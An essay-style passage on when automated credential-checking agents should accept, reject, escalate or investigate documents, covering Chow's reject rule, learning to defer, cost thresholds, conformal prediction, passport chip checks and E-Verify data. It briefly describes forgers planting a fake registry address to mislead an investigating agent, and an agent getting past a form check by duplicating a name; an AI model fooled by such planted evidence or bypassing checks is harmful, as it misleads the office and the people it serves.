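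Defenders reply that the boundary helps their case more than it hurts it, because it separates the legal list of accepted documents from the software's list, and offices tend to confuse the two. Legislatures and treaty bodies drew up the legal list in public, and people can challenge it, whereas a vendor drew up the software's list, perhaps from whatever sample documents it had. Nobody decided that the newcomer's registry was untrustworthy, and the Apostille Convention covers public documents from a member state without naming registries. When a document is on the legal list but not the software's, the case for making the office bear the burden is very strong. Outside the legal list, defenders have only the general argument about honesty and burden, and whether it succeeds depends on the odds and harms of a wrong decision in that office.

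Those who favour acceptance concede that an apostille certifies a document's origin and not its content, but point out that domestic certificates don't prove their content either. The city accepts birth certificates from its own registry without asking whether the clerk recorded the right year in 1968. Demanding proof of content only from foreigners would apply a second standard, since an apostille puts a foreign certificate in roughly the same position as a domestic one. The comparison is fair as long as the foreign registry is about as reliable as the local one. It does not cover the notarised diploma, where the agent has to notice whose signature the apostille certifies.

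The harder objection concerns the words "reasonably appears". Congress wrote them in 1986 for a manager examining a card with the employee present. Even when the government allows a remote examination, the employer has to see the person on live video, and the Department of Justice still requires the form to name the person who examined the documents. An agent usually gets an image, and the stress test by Das and colleagues suggests that its impression of that image may be poor evidence. A program with a reference library might also detect more than a manager can, such as a font error invisible to the eye, and the statute doesn't settle whether a card with such an error still reasonably appears genuine.

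Defenders answer that human examiners miss forgeries too, and that the law knowingly tolerates this, since it requires employers to examine documents but not to authenticate them. They can also restate the standard as a rule that software can follow, under which an agent may hold a document back only if it can name a defect in the document itself, such as an altered date or a photograph that doesn't match. An issuer's absence from the agent's list would never count as a defect. Under this rule the agent doesn't have to judge whether a document seems genuine overall, which avoids much of the trouble with unreliable models. But the agent would also accept every forgery in which it finds no defect, and it will seldom find one in a document for which it has no reference.

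## The case for escalating to a person

An agent with no reference for the newcomer's certificate has little basis for accepting or rejecting it. People who favour escalation think it should instead pass the case to a reviewer, who can telephone the registry, find a colleague who reads the language, or ask the newcomer what the stamp in the corner means. But a reviewer's time costs money and the newcomer has to wait, so an agent that escalated everything would be useless. The hard part is deciding which cases justify the expense and delay, a problem engineers started working on in the 1950s with machines that read cheques.

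### From cheque readers to learning to defer

In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a machine that reads numerals in magnetic ink should decline to read a character. Worn print or electrical noise could make a 4 look much like a 9. Chow's design computes the expected loss from giving each possible answer and from giving none, then picks the option with the smallest expected loss. The losses can differ from one error to another. Chow remarks that reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9, presumably because a clerk would notice an asterisk in the middle of a sum. Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel both appear in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

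When Chow's machine "rejects" a character, it sends the paper for special handling, such as a rescan or manual inspection. Engineers still call this the "reject option", though it is a form of escalation and does not mean turning an applicant away.

By 1970 Chow had reduced the rule to a single threshold. The machine hands a case over when the probability of its best answer falls below the threshold, and no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer handovers. Chow also warned that handovers seldom reduce errors one for one, because the machine would have got many of those cases right.

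Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known. Later work on selective prediction covers machines that have only learned from examples. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener described such a machine as a pair of functions, one that gives the answer and one that decides whether to answer. They studied the trade-off between coverage (the share of cases answered) and selective risk (the error rate on those cases). They showed that, under ideal conditions, a machine can avoid all errors on the cases it answers if it answers only when every rule that fits its training examples gives the same result.

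This describes the newcomer's problem rather well. An agent trained on certificates from listed registries might have learned either that genuine certificates carry a seal or that they come from listed registries. Both rules fit everything it has seen but give different answers about her certificate, so the agent should abstain. The ideal conditions are hard to meet, though, because the examples must contain no mistakes and the true rule must be among those the agent considers. Nobody can check every rule that a large neural network might have learned, either.

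Geifman and El-Yaniv made the idea practical for neural networks in 2017. Their method takes a trained network and a set of labelled examples the network has not seen, and looks for a confidence threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit. On ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in 1,000 categories, they guaranteed with 99.9 per cent probability that the network would be wrong on no more than 2 per cent of the cases it answered, and it still answered almost 60 per cent of them all. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. The guarantee holds for new photographs from the same source as the examples.

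All this work assigns a fixed penalty to a handover and ignores what happens afterwards. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel objected that the person who receives the case also makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some kinds of case than on others. Their approach, which they called learning to defer, trained a model to take this into account, so that it could keep a case it was unsure about if the person was likely to do worse. Two years later, Mozannar and Sontag trained the model and the deferral rule together from the expert's past decisions, and proved that enough data would lead to the best division of labour.

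A city office could use this if, say, its reviewers were excellent with Polish certificates and poor with Vietnamese ones. But the agent would have to learn that from past decisions, and there are none for a registry no reviewer has dealt with.

### One threshold

The simplest version of the rule takes two lines of algebra. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it for agents built on language models. Let c be the probability that the agent's own verdict is right, W the cost of a wrong verdict and E the cost of escalating. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and W if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − c) × W. Escalating costs E every time. The agent should therefore escalate when

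E < (1 − c) × W, which is the same as c < 1 − E/W.

If an error is four times as bad as a referral, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure it is right. If an error is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98 per cent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of several models and found that they were often far from what the relative harms would justify.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model, in which a classifier abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Engineers often apply this rule with an estimated probability instead of the true one.

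### Two kinds of error

A single W is too crude for an office that checks credentials, because wrongly refusing the newcomer and wrongly registering a forger do different amounts of harm to different people. Let p be the probability that the document is genuine, R the harm of rejecting a genuine document, and A the harm of accepting a forged one. The three options then have these expected costs:

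- Rejecting costs p × R, because it does harm only if the document is genuine.
- Accepting costs (1 − p) × A, because it does harm only if the document is forged.
- Escalating costs E.

Escalating has a lower expected loss than rejecting when E < p × R, or p > E/R. It has a lower expected loss than accepting when E < (1 − p) × A, or p < 1 − E/A. So the agent should escalate when p is between E/R and 1 − E/A, reject when p is below that range, and accept when p is above it.

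Suppose the office sets R at 400, A at 2,000 and E at 40. The unit doesn't matter because the rule uses only their ratios. The lower limit is 40/400, or 0.10, and the upper limit is 1 − 40/2,000, or 0.98.

| Probability that the document is genuine | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Cost of escalating | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1,900 | 40 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 200 | 1,000 | 40 | Escalate |
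| 0.95 | 380 | 100 | 40 | Escalate |
| 0.99 | 396 | 20 | 40 | Accept |

The row for 0.95 is probably closest to the newcomer's case. Her certificate is very likely genuine, and an agent that could only accept or reject it should accept it. Accepting 100 such certificates would let in 5 forgeries and cost 10,000, while rejecting them all would turn away 95 honest people and cost 38,000. Sending all 100 to a reviewer would cost 4,000.

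The band is wide because a referral costs much less than either error. It narrows as E rises, and with these values of R and A it disappears once E passes about 333. The agent should then never escalate, and should accept any document that is more than about 83 per cent likely to be genuine. For a library card, a wrongful refusal might cost 20, a wrongful acceptance 30 and a reviewer's time still 40, so escalation would not be worthwhile however unsure the agent was.

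*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes when both kinds of error are equally serious. If a referral counts as a fraction c of an error, the system hands over every case whose probability of belonging to a given class falls in the symmetrical band between c and 1 − c.

This version of the rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, since it counts no loss from an escalated case beyond E. That is true by definition for DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose agent tries to predict what the person it works for would decide. But a reviewer can be wrong about whether a registrar in another country issued the newcomer's certificate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies agents that escalate to a stronger AI model and allows for that model's mistakes. If the stronger model is right with probability q, the single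 threshold falls from 1 − E/W to q − E/W, so the agent should escalate less often when the model is less reliable. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so the case for escalating to them also depends on their error rate.

### What developers ask of their agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on when their models should stop and ask, but neither gives a formula. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task. It wants Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as asking a question and doing other work in the meantime, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also asks Claude to be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then.

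In the comparison, a long wait means a high E, and an action that nobody can undo means a high W. But to an administrative agent, turning down an application may not look destructive, because it deletes no files, spends no money, and leaves the newcomer free to apply again. An agent that looked out for dramatic actions might ask a person before deleting a duplicate record, but refuse a newcomer's certificate without asking.

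Another passage in the constitution applies more closely to a parse failure. Anthropic tells Claude that it may report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, and that this is much better than getting round a safeguard. If the form requires a family name and the newcomer has none, the agent should report this to the office rather than type her only name twice to get past the check.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, distinguishes two ways an agent can go wrong (OpenAI, 2025). The agent may pursue the wrong goal, perhaps because it misunderstood the user. To prevent this, OpenAI recommends that the agent consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The agent may also understand the task but carry it out badly. To prevent that, OpenAI recommends limiting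 side effects, avoiding errors of fact and reasoning, and expressing uncertainty.

The newcomer's certificate belongs under the second heading. The agent knows that the office wants to register people with genuine certificates, but it doesn't know a fact about a registry. Under this guidance it should express its uncertainty, but it can't if the only output it can send is "valid" or "not valid". In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Filling in a missing file name is sensible, but filling in a missing day and month of birth would be a mistake.

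OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new edition groups its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two editions similar in philosophy and in practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

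An office that deploys one of these models therefore can't leave the question to the developer. It has to supply the probabilities and costs, and both are hard to obtain.

### A probability that nobody has

The rule depends on a reliable estimate of p, which matters most for unfamiliar documents, where p is hardest to estimate. An agent that has seen 10,000 German identity cards can learn how often cards with a certain flaw turn out to be forged, but it can't learn this for certificates from the newcomer's registry because it has seen none. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

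A small bias in an agent's confidence can do a lot of damage. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias moves the effective threshold by the same amount. An agent that should escalate below 98 per cent but overstates its confidence by 10 points will therefore act on anything above 88. In the running example, it would accept a document that is 90 per cent likely to be genuine, at an expected cost of 200, when a referral would cost 40.

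The errors also tend to be hard to detect. Shaikh simulated an agent that passes tasks to a stronger model, and gave some of its failures the same outward signals as successes. When 30 per cent of the failures had these signals, overall accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The agent also escalated less often, in 37 per cent of cases instead of 47, because the failures looked like successes. An office that tracked only the number of referrals would have mistaken this drop for an improvement.

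Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk and colleagues developed, seems to offer a solution, because its guarantee does not depend on the agent's probabilities being right. Suppose the office knows whether each of 99 past documents was genuine or forged. For each one, the agent computes a score for how badly the document fits its true label. The office takes the 95th smallest score as its cutoff. When a new document arrives, the agent scores it against both labels, "genuine" and "forged", and keeps each label whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the agent keeps exactly one label, it acts on that label. If it keeps both or neither, it escalates to a person.

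If the new document resembles the old ones, its score for the true label is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95 per cent chance of landing in the first 95, so the agent wrongly discards the true label at most 5 times in 100. This limit holds even if the scores are crude, although crude scores lead to more referrals.

But the guarantee depends on the new document resembling the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the new case could swap places with any earlier one without changing the probabilities. If all 99 documents came from listed registries, the newcomer's certificate is not exchangeable with them, and its score could take any value. The office could calibrate separately on documents from unlisted registries, but at the 95 per cent level it would need at least 19 of them with known status before the method could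 rule out any label. Documents from the next unlisted registry would still have to resemble those 19.

Even for familiar documents, the 5 per cent covers all cases, not just the ones the agent decides. If the agent decides 50 documents in 100 and escalates the rest, all 5 errors could fall among those 50, making its selective risk 10 per cent.

A better answer from defenders of escalation is that the rule doesn't need an exact p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that under Chow's rule, once a probability is known to be above the threshold, its exact value doesn't affect the decision. The same is true inside the band. In the running example, the agent should escalate the newcomer's certificate whether it is 30 or 95 per cent likely to be genuine, so an estimate that is off by 60 points can still lead to the right decision.

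The office can do without an estimate for each document. If its records show that about 95 per cent of certificates from unlisted registries turn out to be genuine, all of them fall inside the band, and the rule becomes "escalate any certificate from an unlisted registry". This rule is much more robust than a confidence score, but it works only if the software detects that the registry is unlisted.

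Chow's 1970 paper also describes a way to check an agent's probabilities. Suppose the office lowers its threshold from 99 to 97 per cent, and referrals fall from 300 to 200 in every 1,000 documents. The agent now decides 100 more documents, each with a stated 1 to 3 per cent chance of error, so the office should expect 1 to 3 more errors. If an audit of those 100 documents finds 15 errors, the probabilities are wrong. An office could run the same audit on foreign certificates alone.

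### The price of a wrongful refusal

The costs are no easier to find. Chow's rule requires a stated cost for errors and for rejections, according to *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015), but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes that such costs are usually unknown in practice. For a credential check, somebody has to say how bad it is to turn away a person whose credentials are valid.

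An office that finds this weighing distasteful will still do it, because every threshold implies a judgment about how bad each error is compared with a referral. If its agent accepts documents it rates above 98 per cent likely to be genuine and rejects those below 10 per cent, the office is treating an accepted forgery as 50 times as bad as a referral and a wrongful refusal as 10 times as bad. If a vendor chose those thresholds, the vendor made that judgment for the office.

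The result depends heavily on whose losses count. The earlier figure of 400 for a wrongful refusal includes the newcomer's losses. An office that counted only its own losses might set R at 30, the cost of answering her complaint. Rejecting her certificate would then cost at most 30, less than the 40 for a referral, so the agent would never escalate. It would reject every document less than about 98.5 per cent likely to be genuine. The office would be using the same formula as before and could truthfully say that it had minimised its costs.

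The penalty assigned to a referral, E, has the same problem, because it includes the applicant's wait as well as the reviewer's time. If a backlog pushed E from 40 to 120, the upper limit of the band would fall from 0.98 to 0.94, and the agent should accept a certificate that is 95 per cent likely to be genuine instead of referring it. But the backlog also depends on how much the agent escalates. If an office sets its thresholds for a two-day wait, the resulting referrals may lengthen the wait to six weeks and make those thresholds wrong.

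E can also be too high, because it leaves out what the office learns. A reviewer who establishes that the newcomer's registry exists can add it to the list, and the next 39 people with certificates from that registry may need no referral. In the running example, a referral that costs 400 would never be worthwhile for a single case, but spread over 40 applicants it would cost 10 each.

Keeping the probability separate from the costs makes these disputes easier to have. Shaikh recommends this design because an operator whose costs change can recalculate the thresholds without retraining the model. A public office could also buy the estimate of p from a vendor and set R, A and E itself, in public, where applicants could object that their lost weeks are worth more than 30.

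## The case for investigating first and accepting provisionally

The rule for escalation takes as given how likely the document is to be genuine and how much harm a mistake would do. People who favour investigation think the office can often change both. A phone call to the registry might settle whether the newcomer's certificate is genuine, and registering her for two months instead of permanently would limit what a forger could gain. They consider it premature to reject, accept or escalate while evidence is easy to get and the office can still reverse its decision.

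A check is worth making only if its result could change what the office does. If an office would issue a library card regardless of the registry's answer, it has no reason to call. Investigation is more promising in the newcomer's case, where the agent is 95 per cent sure and the office requires 98 per cent to accept.

### What each check proves

The agent can start by comparing a document with an official specimen. The EU's public register, PRADO, describes genuine identity and travel documents, and the Council of the European Union's *About PRADO* lists employers, banks and post services among the intended users. PRADO's information comes from FADO, a system member states also use to share known methods of falsification, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/493 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020).

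A document that matches its specimen may still be a forgery, since forgers can look at PRADO too. A mismatch is better evidence, provided the specimen shows the same edition. The start page of the Council of the European Union's *PRADO* advises users to feel, look at and tilt the document, but an agent with one photograph can only look. PRADO is unlikely to help with the newcomer's birth certificate, which is neither an identity card nor a travel document. Her passport might be there, although the register covers only some documents from outside Europe, according to the Norwegian ID Centre's *PRADO*.

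The issuer's register provides more direct evidence. If the district registry finds an entry with the same number, name and year, a registrar recorded that birth. The agent has to compare all three, because a forger can copy a real entry number onto a certificate with a different name. Even a full match doesn't show that the newcomer is the person in the entry.

An electronic passport is easier to check because the office doesn't have to contact anyone. The software checks the chip's signature against a certificate for the key that signed the passport, then checks that certificate against the issuing country's root certificate. More than 140 states and other bodies issue such passports, according to ICAO's *ePassport Basics*, and many share their certificates through ICAO's Public Key Directory.

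If the signature is valid, the issuing state wrote the data and nobody has altered it. Someone could still have copied the data onto another chip, so some passports support a separate test for cloning, which ICAO's *System Requirements* describes as optional for issuers. The office must then compare the chip with the printed page and the person. For the newcomer, these checks would establish that her state has recorded one name and the year 1968, but they would not directly prove anything about the birth certificate.

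A city office can download the directory's contents for free, but only by hand. According to ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool*, states that join can automate their downloads. States must issue a new list of revoked certificates every 90 days, so an office with last year's copy could trust a key that the issuer has since withdrawn.

The agent can also ask the applicant for a second document. This helps most when the two documents are based on separate evidence. If the passport office relied on the applicant's birth certificate when it issued her passport, the two will match even if the certificate is wrong.

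Suppose 1,000 people bring certificates from unlisted registries, and 950 of the certificates are genuine and 50 are forged. The certificate matches the applicant's passport in 98 per cent of the genuine cases and 90 per cent of the forged ones, because people who buy a certificate usually have it made out in the name on their passport. The registries find a matching entry for 90 per cent of the genuine certificates and 2 per cent of the forged ones. The missing entries for genuine certificates are due to fires, wars and bad filing.

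| Result of the check | Genuine | Forged | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport agrees | 931 | 45 | 95% |
| Passport disagrees | 19 | 5 | 79% |
| Registry finds a matching entry | 855 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Registry finds no entry | 95 | 49 | 66% |

A matching passport barely helps, since 95 per cent of the certificates were genuine to begin with. A matching registry entry raises the probability that a certificate is genuine well past the 98 per cent the office wants. At the earlier costs of 2,000 per accepted forgery and 40 per referral, accepting the 856 confirmed certificates and referring the other 144 costs 7,760, compared with 40,000 for referring all 1,000. Asking the registry first is therefore worthwhile if each inquiry costs less than about 32, including the cost of the applicant's wait.

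About two in three certificates are genuine even when the registry finds no entry, so the agent should refer those cases to a reviewer instead of refusing them.

### Missing keys and specimens

An agent learns even less from a missing key or specimen than from a registry search that finds no entry. Without a country's key, every passport from that country gives the same result, whether genuine or forged, so the passport is unverified rather than invalid. The same is true when a specimen is missing, and the Council acknowledges that PRADO still lacks several European documents and versions.

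Border authorities can program their software to distinguish a passport that fails the signature check from one whose signature cannot be checked. In the example in ICAO's *Domestic Policy and Operational Procedures*, a state that lacks another country's root certificate programs its system to skip the signature check. The system still reads the chip and tests it for cloning, and the officer compares the chip with the printed page and its machine-readable lines. The officer also learns that the signature could not be checked.

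Sometimes the fault lies with the office. Countries' root certificates often come in a signed master list. According to Biometric Update's *What to do if certificates for passive authentication fail*, valid passports start to fail if the certificate behind that signature expires, and staff at the counter are unlikely to guess why. If passports from thirty countries suddenly fail in one morning, an agent should suspect its own list first.

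A revoked key gives the office only a weak reason to doubt any particular passport. ICAO warns that revoking one signing certificate because of fraud can affect up to 150,000 passports, of which probably only a small fraction are fraudulent. If 1 in 1,000 were fraudulent, refusing all 150,000 would turn away 149,850 people with genuine passports to stop 150 with fraudulent ones. ICAO suggests inspecting the passports more closely or treating them as if they had no chip.

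### When to search and when to ask

An agent can always search another database, but the applicant has to wait while it does. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models several agents that can send questions to the same person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search the records for that information or work on parts of the task that don't need it. It can also send the person a question, keep searching while the question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

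Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

The denominator is the probability that all k searches fail, either because the records don't contain the answer or because every search missed it. The numerator is the probability that k searches miss an answer that is there and the next one finds it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5:

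- Before any failure, q(0) = 0.30 / 1 = 0.30.
- After one failure, q(1) = 0.15 / 0.70 = 0.21.
- After two failures, q(2) = 0.075 / 0.55 = 0.14.

The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the records do not contain the answer. After two failures, the probability that they do has dropped from 60 to 27 per cent. The formula assumes that each search has an independent chance of success, so searching the same database three times for the same misspelt name counts as only one search.

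For an agent with nothing else to do on the task, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds, the number of failed searches after which the agent should ask and the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for an answer. Their example uses the same p and α, with penalties of 0.1 for a search, 1 for an answer and 1 for each period of waiting, and the person is available half the time. A search that succeeds during the wait avoids the penalties for the answer and for an expected two periods of waiting, 3 in total. The agent should therefore keep searching while 3 × q(k) is more than 0.1, which holds until five searches have failed.

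When the agent should ask depends on how much an interruption burdens the person. If the burden is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At 3, it should ask after one failed search, and at 8, after three. It can also be better to ask sooner if the agent has other work to do while the person answers.

So under the model, investigating before asking isn't always best. If a reviewer is often free, the agent should probably send them a note about the newcomer's registry straight away, look for the registry while it waits, and cancel the note if the search succeeds.

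Wang and colleagues also prove that no method of ranking each task separately can always identify which question the person should answer first. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't there. If these are the only tasks, the person should help A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, the person should help B first while A's agent searches. That search succeeds three times in four, leaving the person free for C. An office that gives each file a priority score without considering the rest of the queue will sometimes get the order wrong.

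Their own policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 18 per cent lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29 per cent lower than searching once and then asking, and 31 per cent lower than asking in random order. Most of this gain came from planning each task sensibly. The policy's cost was only 1.1 per cent lower than that of agents that planned this way but ignored the queue, though the difference reached 12 per cent in larger simulations with 48 tasks.

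In the model, the person's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct. The agent also never acts on a guess, so the model cannot show whether provisional acceptance is a good idea. Wang and colleagues suggest adding an option to proceed on a guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong.

### Acceptance with a time limit

The model does not include that option, so the trade-off has to be worked out with simpler arithmetic. If a certificate is 95 per cent likely to be genuine, accepting it provisionally is still justified as long as the harm a forger could do in the meantime is less than 19 times the harm the wait would do to the newcomer. The limit is the same as before, but both harms may be much smaller. A two-month registration that lets the newcomer enrol a child in school but not apply for a passport is of little use to a forger.

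American hiring law has a provision like this. A new employee whose Social Security card was stolen can show a receipt for a replacement and then has 90 days to bring the new card. A receipt for a first work permit doesn't count, because the government has not yet decided that the applicant may work. The provision is for people who have lost proof of a permission they already hold. The newcomer's position is closer to theirs than to a first-time applicant's, because a registrar recorded her birth long ago.

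Employers may be less willing to use such arrangements if clerical errors become expensive. In a letter on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, *Request for ICE to Reconsider March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes*, Shen (2026) complains that ICE has effectively removed the ten days employers had to correct technical errors on the form.

E-Verify, which compares the form with government records, also lets people work during an investigation. When the details don't match, it returns a tentative result called a mismatch. According to E-Verify's website, this does not necessarily mean that the employee lacks permission to work. Under E-Verify's *Employer Action Required on Tentative Nonconfirmations*, the employer has ten working days to notify the employee and act on the case. The U.S. Department of Justice says the employer may not suspend an employee or withhold her pay because of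 a mismatch she is contesting.

*E-Verify* (Jenks, 2025), testimony to Congress in favour of making the system compulsory, gives official figures for the 2024 fiscal year that add up to about 729,000 mismatches. Of these, 72,121 (10 per cent) ended with confirmation that the employee could work. Another 7,323 employees contested the result and lost, and 234,660 did not contest it. The remaining 414,966 (57 per cent) were unresolved or still in process, including some that employers had closed as "self-terminated". About 9 per cent of mismatches from the first half of the 2025 fiscal year had ended in confirmation by late September.

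Among the cases that employees contested and the government decided, about 91 per cent ended in confirmation. The share of all mismatches that are mistakes may be lower, because people who know they are authorised to work are more likely to contest. But if employers had been allowed to dismiss people as soon as a mismatch appeared, at least 72,121 authorised workers could have lost their jobs that year.

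Jenks says employees who don't contest are generally unauthorised. This is probably true of many, but Jenks also acknowledges that some employers never give new hires the required chance to correct their records. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS E-Verify Accuracy* (2019) reports that, in an older evaluation, 6.3 per cent of final refusals went to authorised workers, nearly all because of problems matching names, birth dates, numbers or immigration status. No current, externally reviewed error rate is available, according to testimony on the website of the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats.

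People can also miss a deadline because of a government fault. After an outage in October 2025, E-Verify told employers that the lost days would not count towards their deadline for opening cases. A city that gave the newcomer two months should likewise extend the deadline by three weeks if its own staff took that long to write to the registry.

Election officials cannot remove an anonymous ballot from the count once it has gone in, and a voter they turn away cannot come back next week. US law therefore provides for provisional ballots, which officials keep apart until they have checked whether the voter was eligible. All but four states offer them to voters whose eligibility is in question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)*.

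In 2024, Ohio officials counted about three in four provisional ballots and rejected 34,364, according to figures from the advocacy group All Voting is Local. Of the rejected ballots, 22,559 came from people not registered in the state. Officials rejected another 7,053 because the voter had not provided the required identification, which doesn't show that the voter was ineligible.

A provisional ballot preserves the voter's claim but is not counted until officials finish their check. An office can do the same when even temporary acceptance would be too risky. If the newcomer applies for a benefit, the office can withhold the money but record the date she applied, so that she receives the full amount if the registry confirms her certificate.

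### Planted evidence, exposure and permanent grants

A forger who expects the agent to investigate can plant false evidence. For example, the certificate might include the web address of a fake registry that confirms any entry number. Suppose such registries confirm 40 of the 50 forgeries in the earlier example. The office then accepts 895 certificates, 40 of them forged, and refers the other 105, at a total cost of 84,200. That is more than twice the cost of sending every certificate to a reviewer.

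In a trial by Wang and colleagues, AI agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the answer. The decoys included old drafts and the requirements of other purchases, so the trial is weak evidence of how agents would handle documents written to deceive them.

Passport authorities face the same problem with root certificates, since anyone can make a file and put a country's name on it. According to ICAO's *Validating CSCA Certificates*, they have to establish trust in these certificates "out-of-band", meaning through a separate channel. An agent should likewise get the registry's address from a consulate or an official list, and never from the certificate it is checking.

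Contacting the real registry can be worse. If the newcomer fled her government, an inquiry about her birth could reveal where she lives and endanger relatives she left behind. The agent may not know that she is a refugee, particularly if she hasn't yet applied for asylum, so it should ask her whether contact would be dangerous before it writes to anyone. A forger could also say yes, but treating that answer as a sign of forgery would penalise the people who most need protection.

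Some checks avoid the danger. The office can verify a passport's chip with certificates it has already downloaded, without the issuing state learning of it. The Council refers PRADO users with questions about an identity or travel document from any country to a contact point in their own country. Article 25 of the 1951 Refugee Convention goes further by having the host country's authorities provide refugees with the certificates they would normally get from home. Others must give these certificates credence unless there is proof to the contrary.

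Provisional acceptance fails when the office cannot take back what it has granted. A forger may have spent a benefit before the registry replies. If someone has used a forged certificate to read another person's file, cancelling the registration does not undo the disclosure. A temporary registration can also have permanent results if a bank relies on it to open an account and never learns that it was temporary. The office therefore has to print the limits on the registration itself and tell others if it withdraws the registration.

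Cancelling the registration can also hurt an honest applicant more than an immediate refusal would have. After two months, the newcomer may have signed a lease and started a job, relying on her registration. If the registry hasn't replied, the office knows no more about her certificate than it did at the start, so it should extend the registration or send the case to a reviewer.

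## How often automated checks are wrong, and what happened when they were

An office seldom finds out how many of the documents it refused were genuine. Whether applicants return with other papers or give up, nobody rechecks the first document. A laboratory test can measure the error rate because the testers know beforehand which documents are genuine. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two such tests of commercial document checkers, and most of the systems in the second did badly.

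### Seven systems and American state IDs

The second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, ran in Maryland from July 2025 to January 2026. Seven companies entered its document track under code numbers. Their software had to use photographs from several kinds of phone to tell genuine US state IDs from fraudulent ones, which DHS obtained through its own investigators. DHS set a limit of 10 per cent for each error rate and a stricter goal.

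Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of the seven systems exceeded the limit for false rejects and five exceeded the one for false accepts. Only System 6 stayed within both limits, so three systems exceeded both. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives exact rates for Systems 5 and 6 and names the companies behind them, Incode and Microblink.

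| System | Genuine IDs rejected | Fraudulent IDs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 97% | more than 10% |
| 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| 6 (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% |

System 5 rarely rejects an honest applicant, but it accepts about one forgery in seven. System 6 catches nearly every forgery but also rejects honest applicants more often.

System 4 accepted fewer than 3 in 100 genuine IDs and more than 10 in 100 fraudulent ones, so an ID it accepted was more likely to be fraudulent than one it rejected. An office relying on it would have turned away nearly all its honest applicants.

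System 3 had a false accept rate just below 5.7 per cent, but it was the only system to exceed the limit for system errors, in which the software fails to process a document at all. The FIDO Alliance likewise has separate rates for failing to capture an image and failing to extract its data, which helps engineers find the fault.

Accounts of the test differ on how many states' IDs it covered. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California. Microblink (2026) reports more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, while its webinar page, *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), gives 24 states, which fits if DC is counted as a state. The figure of 23 states plus DC is probably right because it is more specific, although it comes from the company that did best in the test and has an interest in making the test look thorough.

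Either way, these documents were familiar, since a company that sells document checks in the United States can be expected to know what a state driving licence looks like, and it chose to enter the test. But even small differences between familiar documents seem to matter. In the Department's earlier test, 12 systems examined 1,000 real state IDs and 1,000 fakes. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, their performance depended on which state had issued the ID and which phone took the picture. That test also led DHS to recommend systems with error rates below 10 per cent, and NIST then included that recommendation in its guidelines.

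If switching from one state's licence to another's changes the result, switching to a birth certificate from a foreign district registry should change it much more. Neither test included such a document, so neither provides a false reject rate for the newcomer's certificate. The rates for state IDs are probably close to the best she could expect.

An average over all applicants can also hide which groups are wrongly rejected more often. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) compared false rejections across demographic groups for each of five commercial products. Volunteers used their own phones to photograph their ID cards and faces, trying the products in random order. Some of the false rejections may have come from the face comparison rather than the card.

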